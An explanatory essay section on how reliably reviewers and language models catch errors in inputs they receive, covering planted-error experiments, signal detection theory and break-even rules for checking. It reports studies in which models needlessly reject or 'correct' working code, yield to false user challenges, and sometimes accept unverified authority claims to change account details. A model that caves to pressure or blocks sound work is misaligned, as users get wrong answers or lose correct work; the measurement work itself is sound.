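Reviewers should catch wrong subanswers more reliably than most of the people in the Moses and automation experiments, because looking for errors is their whole job. Software developers review each other's code, outside experts review manuscripts for journals, and managers at audit firms review junior staff's papers. In most of the experiments below, a single reviewer found between about 30% and 65% of the errors.

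### Why researchers plant errors

To calculate a hit rate, a researcher must know how many errors there were to find, and in real work nobody knows. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied 88 inspections of new code at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. They could count the defects each team found, but not those it missed.

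One way to estimate the total is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count wild animals. Two reviewers read the same code separately. If the first finds *n*₁ defects, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* defects are on both lists, then:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

If one reviewer finds 10 defects and a second finds 8, including 4 of the same ones, the second has found 40% of the first one's defects. She probably finds about 40% of all defects, so her 8 suggest a total of 20. This assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. At Lucent, inspectors often found completely different defects, which left no overlap from which to estimate the total.

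Porter and colleagues instead compared the number of defects found per thousand lines, as if all the code were equally faulty. By this measure, larger teams and second inspections made no significant difference. The researchers call the measure inaccurate, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Planting errors solves the counting problem, because the experimenter knows how many there are and where. It also allows an estimate of the natural errors in the same text, if reviewers find the same share of both kinds:

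estimated natural errors = natural errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

If a reviewer finds 5 of 8 planted errors and 10 natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the text had an estimated 16 natural errors, of which 6 remain. If natural errors are only half as easy to find, the estimate rises to 32, of which 22 remain.

Planted errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An experimenter who changes a single number may create an obvious clash with the surrounding text, whereas a worker who misunderstood the task will have made the rest of the text fit the mistake. But experimenters often leave out the most obvious errors so the test isn't too easy.

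### Spreadsheets

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. They then inspected it again in 20 groups of three and found 83%.

The groups found no errors that their members hadn't already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Merging the three members' lists without a meeting would have worked at least as well. If all eight errors had been equally hard to find, three people working separately who each found 63% of them should have found about 95% between them. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some errors were hard for nearly everyone to find.

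In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues gave 113 business students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students found about half of them. Those who read the spreadsheet on paper found more errors than those who read it on a screen, but they also took longer, which may explain the difference.

Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the resulting numbers. This is surprising, because a formula that adds up the wrong cells shows the mistake directly. Either the students made little use of the formulas, or most of the planted errors were just as visible in the numbers. A printout with each formula directly below its result didn't help students find errors, but students who used it seemed to mark fewer correct cells as wrong.

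Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. The rate varies widely between errors. In one study he cites, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60% found even the simplest ones, and nobody found all 14.

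### Code

According to Panko's review, a single person inspecting program code finds 20% to 40% of the errors, and a team finds 60% to 80%. The single-person range comes from experiments dating from 1978 to 1997.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment that also tested whether a review written by a language model helps. In it, 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience reviewed short programs in Java or Python. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a warning against trusting such reviews too much.

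The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 programs, between one and seven in each. They avoided very obvious ones, such as bugs that crash the program. Most made the code slower or harder to maintain, for example by duplicating a section, but wouldn't make a program give wrong results. Some were serious, such as a conversion to hexadecimal numbers that used base 8 instead of base 16.

Each developer worked from nothing, from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), or from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last kind themselves but presented it as automatic. There were 24 reviews of each kind:

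| Starting point | Problems in the final review (average) | Planted problems found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% |
| A review listing all the planted problems | 9.6 | 100% |

ChatGPT's reviews made the final reports longer but didn't help developers find more of the planted problems, even though the reviews already contained 42% of those problems on average. Developers found half of the problems without help, so if they had kept all the ones in the reviews and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%.

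ChatGPT and the developers tended to find the same easy problems, which could explain part of the shortfall. But developers who started from ChatGPT's review also searched differently. They mostly commented on the places it mentioned, and together they covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those who started without a review.

The additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that developers had found unaided averaged 1.8, and other problems from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automatic reviews helped with minor problems but not with severe ones. Their evidence on severe problems comes only from the planted ones and is imprecise. ChatGPT's review had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the margin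 of error runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them.

None of the reviews saved time, not even those that listed every planted problem. Developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They kept almost all the comments in the complete reviews, but those comments were correct, so this doesn't show that they would have rejected a wrong one.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the paper by Yang and colleagues that cites this experiment, introduces CRBugBench, a set of code changes that each contain a known bug. The best AI reviewer, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in public projects within its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Developers who started from one of these newer reviews might do better than those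 in the 2024 experiment, but a better review could also encourage them to search less themselves.

### Peer review

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest experiment on planted errors in scientific papers, which involved 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer was due to receive three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method.

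On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%). They averaged 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. Houghton (2022) reports in *Keep calm and carry on* that they found a smaller share of the minor errors, about one in five.

Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments. It can invalidate a whole trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

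These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed. Houghton points out that some recommended rejection before listing every error, and an editor who knows of two fatal flaws doesn't need to hear about the other seven. Schroter and colleagues had also told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study, so some may have put in less effort than for a real submission.

However, stopping early can't explain the whole result. Reviewers who did not recommend rejecting the seriously flawed paper found fewer errors than those who did, although they had more reason to keep reading.

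### Proofreading and auditing

Spelling mistakes are easier to find than errors of method, because a reader can recognise most of them from a single word. In the studies Panko reviewed, people found 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. The detection rate falls for longer words and harder texts.

Daneman and Stainton reported in 1993 that students had more trouble finding errors in their own essays than in other people's. Writers may read what they meant to say instead of the words on the page. Familiarity alone is unlikely to be the cause, since earlier experiments had found that reading someone else's text beforehand can improve proofreading.

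This resembles how the models corrected an error in a user's message but not in their own output, though the causes may differ. Proofreading experiments compare a person's own text with a stranger's, while Tsui gave models the same text under two labels.

People catch some of their own mistakes without help. Panko describes a 1984 study in which people solving statistical problems found many of their errors by pausing for a routine check when nothing had seemed wrong. They failed to resolve some of their suspicions, and many errors raised no suspicion.

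In auditing, junior staff record their checks of a company's accounts in working papers, and more senior colleagues review them. As in the yogurt tree, the reviewer relies on tests that someone else performed. In 1994, Ramsay compared how well managers and seniors, who rank below them, found errors planted in working papers. Managers were better at finding conceptual errors, such as a test that couldn't support the conclusion drawn from it, while seniors were better at finding mechanical errors, such as a wrong total. A single detection rate for auditors would hide this difference.

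The table brings together the main results. The shares are hit rates, and don't show how often reviewers objected to something correct.

| Task | Reviewers | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, alone (Panko, 1999) | 60 students | 8 planted | 63% |
| Same spreadsheet, in groups of three | 20 groups | 8 planted | 83% |
| One-page spreadsheet (Galletta and colleagues) | 113 business students | 8 planted | About 50% |
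| Spreadsheets, nine experiments (Panko, 2016) | More than 1,000 people | Various | 60% |
| Code, older studies (Panko, 2016) | Single inspectors | Various | 20–40% |
| Code, no automatic review (Tufano and colleagues) | Developers, 24 reviews | 1 to 7 planted per program | 50% (median) |
| Code, with ChatGPT's review | Developers, 24 reviews | 1 to 7 planted per program | 50% (median) |
| Medical papers, major errors (Schroter and colleagues) | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 planted per paper | 29–33% |
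| Medical papers, minor errors | 418 to 522 per paper | 5 planted per paper | 17–22% |
| Spelling (Panko, 2016) | Various | Simple / complex | 81% / 66% |

### Error type, speed, training and expertise

The kind of error seems to affect detection more than the field does. Within a single spreadsheet, detection rates ranged from less than 10% to nearly 60%, a range wider than the gap between the spreadsheet and peer review averages.

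Omissions are especially hard to find. In the yogurt tree, the root node can recompute node A's answer of 18 packs because the number is on the page. But nothing on the page looks wrong if node B leaves out a deposit that the shop charges on each pack. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with missing evidence.

Omissions are also common among the errors people make naturally. In one experiment that Panko describes, 31% of the errors people made while building a spreadsheet were omissions, 45% were errors of logic and 23% were mechanical, such as pointing to the wrong cell. In another, 53% were omissions. That task involved crews of two working three eight-hour days, and most of the people who made omissions left out one of those three numbers. An experimenter who plants only typing errors will therefore measure how often people find mechanical errors, the smallest group in the first experiment.

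People find fewer errors when they read faster or grow tired, so Panko's review recommends inspecting no more than about 100 lines of code an hour, for about an hour at a time. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment worked far faster. The researchers recorded a little over 50 hours for 72 reviews, or roughly 40 minutes each, and the programs averaged 250 lines. The developers might have found more than 50% of the errors if they had read more slowly, but the experiment didn't test this.

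Training has helped peer reviewers only a little. In the *BMJ* trial, some reviewers attended a workshop and others received a self-study package. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, and rates this as low-certainty evidence. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training.

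The evidence on checklists is less direct. Cochrane found two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which editors emailed reviewers a reminder to check the items on a reporting checklist. The reminders made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported those items, a finding Cochrane rates as moderate-certainty evidence. The trials didn't measure whether a checklist helps reviewers find errors. Reminding reviewers to use a checklist is also different from requiring them to fill it in.

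General experience seems to help less than one might expect. In an earlier study cited by Panko, Galletta and colleagues found that experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than others but finished sooner. Years of programming experience also had no measurable effect among the developers reviewing code. Ramsay's results with auditors suggest that if experience moves a person's attention from arithmetic to judgement, it will raise the hit rate for judgement errors and lower it for arithmetic errors, with little change in the average. In the mammography experiment, every case required the same expert judgement, and the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others.

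A reviewer's opinion of the conclusion can also affect how many errors they find. Emerson and colleagues gave reviewers one of two versions of an invented paper, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other reported no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the no-effect version and rated the identical methods section higher in the positive version. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to detect a wrong subanswer when it leads to the answer they expected.

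### When errors are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simplified version of airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for a tool:

| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

On these figures, an airport that tested its staff with a weapon in every second bag would expect them to miss 7% of weapons, but they would miss 30% in normal work.

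When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they say a target is there. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues indicated that this is mainly a change in bias. People miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from images without one stays about the same. This is sensible up to a point, because an ambiguous shape is much less likely to be a weapon if weapons almost never appear.

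The same reasoning applies to a worker who receives subanswers. If node A has been right 99 times out of 100, a small oddity in its next answer is probably harmless. Over time the worker accepts node A's answers more readily, including the wrong ones. The effect isn't limited to images, since people also caught more distorted questions like the one about Moses when they were more common.

Panko estimates that people make mistakes in about 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial steps, such as writing a formula or a line of code, before anyone checks the work. Outside an experiment, reviewers seldom see a paper with nine major errors.

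### What a test with many planted errors measures

The prevalence effect suggests that a test with several planted errors on a page overstates how well people find errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. A reader who has found three mistakes on a page knows that the page is unreliable and looks harder for more.

But planting many errors can also lower the share that people find. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper may stop, as some of the *BMJ* reviewers did, and radiologists who find one abnormality on a scan are more likely to miss a second. If Schroter and colleagues had planted one major error per paper instead of nine, reviewers might have found it more than 30% of the time because they would have kept reading, or less often because the rest of the paper was sound. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but it does show that reviewers often recommended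 against rejecting papers with nine major errors.

Direct comparisons between planted and natural errors are scarce. Panko mentions two studies of software that checks spreadsheets. In one, the software caught 27% of the planted errors. In the other, it found far fewer of the errors developers had made themselves. The studies used different spreadsheets, and the second left out some of the software's features, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap. Gong and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. Step-by-step reasoning protected two receiver models well against injected errors, but not against natural errors made by another model.

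People can find very few natural errors. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, finding about two each on average. A discrepancy here means two statements that can't both be true, so readers needed no outside knowledge to spot one. The readers ranged from medical students to professors, and 39 discrepancies is far more than normal for one article, so this rate isn't typical of peer review either.

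When researchers use natural errors instead of planted ones, the total is again unknown, because they can include only errors that someone has found. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs in CRBugBench's public projects before the code was accepted, and the other half were found only later. The best AI reviewer identified 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second, so the bugs that people missed were harder for the model too. Bugs that nobody has found yet are probably harder still, so the 71.9% average likely overstates the share of all bugs that the model would identify.

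In some of the failures on CRBugBench, AI reviewers accepted a misleading code comment or change description as true and judged the code on that basis. A test with planted errors would not detect this kind of failure unless the experimenter also rewrote the description to match the error.

Better tests would copy errors that workers have really made, include omissions, spread the errors thinly and report the results by type. Such tests are expensive to run with human reviewers, because at one error in every 50 documents, testing people on 100 errors takes 5,000 documents. This helps explain why so many experiments put eight errors on one page. Language models can read 5,000 documents cheaply, and if they start each one with no memory of the last, they can't learn during the test how common errors are. Their hit rates should therefore depend less on how many documents contain an error, though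 a single document full of errors could still prompt them to look for more.

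## How much a worker should trust what it is given

A worker in a divided task has to use its inputs as well as judge them, while a reviewer only has to find errors. Checking takes time from the worker's other tasks, and rejecting a correct subanswer also does harm. The worker therefore needs a policy for when to trust what it receives.

People face the same choice in conversation. They depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to honest mistakes and to lies. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for managing this risk. Some check the source (whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning), and others check the content (whether the message fits what the listener already knows). In the yogurt tree, the root node would check the source by looking up how often node A had been right before. It would check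 the content by comparing the 72 yogurts in 18 packs with the 60 that Terry needs.

Sperber and his co-authors think that whether a speaker's incompetence is worth watching for depends on how much effort the watching takes and how reliable it is. They consider dishonesty the bigger problem, because the interests of speaker and listener rarely match exactly and the speaker may gain from deceiving the listener.

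*Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, by the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014), proposes that people normally presume others are honest and become suspicious only in particular circumstances. Levine argues on his website that this default makes sense because it allows efficient communication and most communication is honest, though it leaves people open to occasional deceit. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares this theory with a rival in which people weigh whatever information they have about a possible lie. The two theories involve different mental processes but often predict the same behaviour.

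Levine's argument is about lies, and most wrong subanswers are honest mistakes. Part of it still applies, since a worker whose inputs are nearly always right also gains by accepting them quickly. But an honest colleague can still misread a price list and report the wrong price. For such mistakes, the useful part of Sperber and his co-authors' account is how much effort a check takes and how reliable it is.

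### Why a worker can't re-derive everything

The most cautious policy is for a worker to recompute every input it is given. Suppose nodes A and B each need ten minutes, and the root node needs five to combine their answers. One worker doing everything would take 25 minutes. If A and B work at the same time, the divided task takes 15. But if the root node then repeats their work before combining the answers, the task takes 35 minutes, longer than one worker would need.

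This policy is impossible for larger tasks. In Ought's example, a person with 15 minutes delegates to 100 copies of themselves. If each copy works for 15 minutes, repeating all their work would take 25 hours. Dividing the work also gives a worker access to knowledge it lacks. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on the expertise of others.

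Re-deriving an answer can also make it worse. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the drafts that Gong and colleagues used were right far more often than the receiver was when working alone, so a receiver that always used its own answer would have lost much of the benefit of the drafts.

Some checks take much less work than the original task. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm the answer takes a minute. A worker can keep most of the benefit of dividing up the work if it has checks like this one and knows when to use them.

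### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures a worker's sensitivity separately from its bias. It assumes that each input arouses some amount of suspicion, that wrong inputs arouse more on average, and that the worker flags everything above a threshold. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
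- bias: *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) ÷ 2

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(50%) = 0. Likewise, *z*(90%) = 1.28 and *z*(10%) = −1.28.

Sensitivity is how much more suspicion wrong inputs arouse, on average, than right ones. It is zero if the worker flags both equally often, as the root node does with the misread price of $5.20. Bias is the position of the threshold for flagging. A negative value means the worker flags readily, and a positive value means it flags reluctantly.

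Consider two workers who each receive 1,000 inputs, of which 5 in every 100 are wrong:

| | Suspicious worker | Trusting worker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs flagged (*H*) | 90% | 50% |
| Right inputs flagged (*F*) | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Flags on the 50 wrong inputs | 45 | 25 |
| Flags on the 950 right inputs | 475 | 95 |
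| Justified flags | 45 of 520 (8.7%) | 25 of 120 (20.8%) |

The two workers are equally good at telling wrong inputs from right ones. The suspicious worker misses 5 errors while the trusting one misses 25, but more than nine in ten of the inputs the suspicious worker flags are right. Most of the inputs the trusting worker flags are also right, because right inputs are much more common than wrong ones.

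Suppose both workers discard every input they flag. If discarding a right input does as much harm as discarding a wrong one does good, both workers do worse than one that flags nothing. The suspicious worker discards 20 more wrong inputs than the trusting one, but also 380 more right ones, so it does better only if discarding a wrong input does more than 19 times as much good as discarding a right one does harm.

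### Seven models and a user who disagrees

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and bias in seven language models. Each model answered multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it gave the same answer four times. A simulated user then told the model to switch to a wrong answer if its own was right, or to the right answer if its own was wrong.

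The messages never included an argument. In some the user just disagreed, and in others the user claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook. Users who cited a textbook named it and claimed that it settled the point, but didn't report what it said, and the model couldn't look it up. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

Basta and colleagues call it a hit when a model yields to a correct challenge, and a false alarm when it yields to a wrong one. To match the definitions above, treat the user's message as the input and resisting it as flagging it. A hit is then a wrong challenge that the model resists, and a false alarm is a right one that it resists. This leaves *d′* unchanged and reverses the sign of *c*. The table shows the change from plain disagreement to a citation:

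| Model | Wrong challenges resisted (hits) | Right challenges resisted (false alarms) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 97.2% → 86.0% | 60.5% → 30.3% | 1.63 → 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.0% → 86.0% | 54.0% → 33.3% | 1.64 → 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 47.3% → 22.0% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 0.89 → 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 44.5% → 19.3% | 16.1% → 9.5% | 0.85 → 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 26.0% → 26.0% | 10.4% → 14.1% | 0.62 → 0.43 |
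| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.7% → 2.7% | 20.9% → 7.3% | 0.68 → −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.2% → 4.0% | 0.9% → 2.0% | too close to the limit to estimate |

(The plain disagreements include some in which the user also mentioned being, for example, a student or a manager. For their main comparison, the researchers left those out.)

OpenAI's two GPT-6 models had by far the highest sensitivity, but they rejected more than half of the correct challenges when the user simply disagreed. Llama accepted almost every challenge.

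Citations made five of the seven models more likely to yield. They also lowered sensitivity in DeepSeek and the three Ministral models. That drop is more striking because the real textbooks always supported right answers, so a model that recognised them should have found it easier to tell right challenges from wrong ones.

Basta and colleagues hold that a citation the model can't check should have no effect. That standard may be too strict. If people who name a textbook are usually right, it is reasonable for the model to yield to them more often, much as Levine says it is reasonable to presume honesty. A loss of sensitivity is harder to defend, because it means the model became worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones.

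More forceful wording mostly had little effect, but it made Ministral 3 14B yield more often and the two GPT-6 models yield less often.

#### An instruction to demand evidence

The researchers then told three models to treat insistence, repetition and claims of expertise as reasons to re-check an answer rather than to change it. When a user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna now resisted 99.3% of wrong challenges, up from 93.3%, but also 68.1% of right ones, up from 39.2%. Its sensitivity didn't reliably improve, so the instruction mainly shifted its bias toward keeping its answer.

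Llama's resistance to supposed experts rose from 2.7% to 89.3% when they were wrong and from 1.4% to 62.0% when they were right. It was the only model whose sensitivity improved by the researchers' test, which required greater sensitivity than under either the ordinary prompt or a brief warning not to simply agree with the user. Llama passed only for citations, and part of the gain may come from its having yielded to nearly everything before. Ministral 3 3B hardly changed.

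The instruction told models to ask for the user's reasoning when the user gave none, but the simulated user never answered such questions, which made this a hard test. A real user with a good reason could have replied, and the model might then have accepted the correction.

#### A signal the model can rely on

In a second experiment, the same models acted as customer-support agents. Their instructions allowed them to change an account's email address only if a system message reported that the user had entered a valid code. Five of the seven, including DeepSeek and Llama, never changed the address without that message in 960 conversations each, whatever the user claimed. They acted on at least 98% of the verified requests.

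A model that gives in to nearly any challenge about a law or physics question can still resist pressure when its instructions specify which evidence decides the matter. Basta and colleagues conclude that yielding on answers doesn't predict breaking a policy. In divided tasks, a reliable, visible signal of whether a subanswer has passed a check may help more than a general instruction to be careful. The evidence comes from a single kind of request, though. Even there, Ministral 3 3B accepted claims of authority in 36% of the unverified conversations that contained them, and Ministral 3 8B refused half of the verified requests.

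### When to discard a flagged input

A worker that flags an input still has to decide what to do with it. Let *G* be the average gain from removing a wrong input and *D* the average harm from removing a right one. If a share *p* of the flags is justified, discarding a flagged input changes the result on average by:

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

This is positive when *p*, the share of flags that are justified (the precision), is greater than *D* ÷ (*G* + *D*), the break-even precision. If the gain and the harm are equal, the break-even precision is 50%. If removing a right input does three times as much harm as removing a wrong one does good, it is 75%.

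The experiments in which Gong and colleagues hid drafts from the receiving model give values for *G* and *D*. On BIRD, the database queries, hiding a wrong draft gained 10.9 points and hiding a right one lost 20.7, so the break-even precision is 20.7 ÷ 31.6, or 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the break-even precision is 25.4 ÷ 27.1, or 94%. Both percentages match their reported figures. They report no break-even figure for MuSiQue, but their averages imply a harm of about 18.9 points and a break-even precision of 74%.

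The formula can also predict what should have happened when they hid the drafts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had flagged:

| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even precision | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Gemini's precision | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Predicted change in score | +3.4 | +0.4 | −2.7 |
| Measured change in score | +6.0 | +1.4 | −1.2 |

The formula gives the correct direction for all three changes, although the last two are small enough that they could be due to chance. All three results were better than predicted. The formula treats flagged drafts as typical, but Gemini may have flagged wrong drafts that did more damage than average, or correct drafts that the receiver didn't need.

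Break-even precision is so high on 2WikiMultihopQA because removing a wrong draft gained only 1.7 points. The receiver could seldom answer those questions by itself, so a wrong draft did little harm. Right drafts were also far more common than wrong ones. The detector's hit rate would therefore have to be about 97 times its false alarm rate for discarding flagged drafts to help. On BIRD, where most drafts were wrong, a ratio of 1.2 would be enough.

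The response to a flag can matter as much as the detector. Gong and colleagues also passed flagged questions to a different model without the draft. By the same arithmetic, this lowers the break-even precision on 2WikiMultihopQA from 94% to about 33%, just under the 35% that Gemini achieved. The score rose from 74.2% to 76.9% instead of falling, though this change is also small enough to be due to chance. A worker can accept many more false alarms if it has a good alternative to the flagged input than if it must do without.

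### The cost of false alarms

Many of the tests described earlier measured only how often a model objects to something wrong. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, also counted objections to sound questions. They compared several methods for catching false presuppositions, many of which extract a question's assumptions and check each one. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on sound ones.

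The checking step was the weak point. On simple statements about people and things, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 3 Flash each rejected 92.3% of the false ones without consulting any documents. But Gemini also rejected 26% of the true statements, and Qwen rejected 74%. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a model distinguishes false statements from true ones, was therefore about 2.1 for Gemini and 0.8 for Qwen. On statements about cancer, even Gemini rejected 67% of the true ones.

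Gemini often did worse when asked to reason before judging. When it had all the available documents, reasoning raised the share of false statements it rejected from 95.0% to 96.7%, but also raised the share of true statements it rejected from 34% to 49%. Web search helped slightly.

To estimate how the methods would perform in practice, Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13% of them. They weighted each method's scores to match, giving 13% of the weight to faulty questions and 87% to sound ones. Having the model simply answer the question scored best. Asking it first whether the question contained a false presupposition scored worst on all four test sets.

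That ranking depends on the chosen share and weighting. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be 8% or 20%, and Wang and colleagues expect it to be higher in fields such as medicine, where many people asking know little about the subject. The weighting treats needlessly correcting a true belief as just as bad as confirming a false one to the same degree, but confirming a false belief about cancer treatment could be far more serious.

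#### Overcorrection in code review

Software developers increasingly ask models to review code, and a false alarm in a review means rejecting a working program. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to judge each solution from the task description alone, without running the program. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The longest prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

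On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs when it only had to say yes or no, and almost none with the longest prompt. But its rejections of correct programs rose from 184 (36%) to 451 (88%).

Sensitivity, calculated from Jin and Chen's error rates, barely changed in several other cases. The table shows the change from the shortest to the longest prompt:

| Model and test set | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Sensitivity |
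|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 91.5% → 94.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.03 → 2.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 93.4% → 94.6% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 1.29 → 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, QuixBugs | 95.0% → 97.5% | 40.0% → 50.0% | 1.90 → 1.96 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, MBPP | 94.8% → 95.7% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 1.34 → 1.06 |

The longer prompt mostly made these models more likely to object, as did the instruction that Basta and colleagues tested. On HumanEval, however, Mistral Small accepted more programs, both correct and faulty, when it had to explain its answer but not provide a fix.

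The explanations show what the mistaken objections were about. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of them and found that 48% claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% complained about a requirement that the description didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. (Some task descriptions are very short, so a few of these objections may be reasonable readings of an unclear request.)

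A false alarm does more damage if the worker then "corrects" the input. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval and to rewrite any that needed changes. All the solutions were correct, but GPT-4o accepted only 42% of them. Most of its rewrites were harmless, but for about 10% of the solutions, or about one in six of those it rejected, it suggested a program that no longer worked.

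Cihan and colleagues ran the same test on 492 programs written by AI tools, slightly over half of them faulty. GPT-4o repaired 67.8% of the faulty programs and broke 10.4% of the correct ones. By the formula for break-even precision, a developer who always used the model's version would end up with more correct programs only if more than about 13% were faulty to begin with (10.4 ÷ (67.8 + 10.4)). If 5% were faulty, using every suggestion would break more programs than it repaired.

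Much stronger successors to the models in both code review studies have since come out, so current false alarm rates may be lower. The trade-off will remain for any reviewer with limited sensitivity.

### Deming's rule

The calculations so far assume that an input has already been flagged, but a worker must also decide whether to check an input at all. The statistician W. Edwards Deming popularised a rule for making this decision in factories that receive parts from suppliers. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, *k*₂ the cost of fixing the problem after a faulty part has gone into a product, and *p* the share of parts that are faulty.

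Inspecting every part costs *k*₁ per part. Inspecting none costs *p* × *k*₂ per part on average. So the factory should inspect everything if *p* is greater than *k*₁ ÷ *k*₂, and nothing if it is smaller. Inspecting half the parts costs the average of the two, so it is never cheaper than the cheaper option as long as the share of faulty parts stays the same.

Suppose that checking a subanswer takes one minute, and that tracing and repairing a wrong one later takes 50. Checking then saves time on average if the subanswer has more than a 1 in 50, or 2%, chance of being wrong. Panko estimates that people make mistakes in 1% to 5% of simple steps. That range includes 2%, so whether to check depends on how often the particular worker that supplied the subanswer makes mistakes.

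Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every fault and never condemns a good part. Without those assumptions, checking pays if:

*p* × *H* × *k*₂ > *k*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *F* × *D*

Here *D* is the time lost to each false alarm. A check that catches 60% of errors, about the average for people inspecting spreadsheets, raises the threshold in the example from 2% to 3.3%. If it also flags 10% of right subanswers, and each false alarm takes five minutes to settle, the threshold rises to 4.9%. Checking everything may then take more time than it saves, even where it would be worthwhile with a perfect inspector.

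The loss from a missed error also varies from input to input. It is larger for a figure that many workers share or build on, which favours checking at the handoff. It is largest when nothing later in the process will expose the mistake. A factory tests the finished product, but nobody may ever notice that the total for Terry's yogurt should be $75, not $78. In that case *k*₂ has to include the harm done by the wrong answer itself.

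### When trust is the better policy

By this reasoning, trusting an input is better than doubting it when errors are too rare to justify the effort of checking, or when a mistake would be easy to fix later. Trust is also better when the worker can't tell wrong inputs from right ones, as with the misread price of $5.20. Discarding that figure would leave the root node with no price. Giving the node the price list would raise its sensitivity, while a warning to be suspicious would mostly change its bias.

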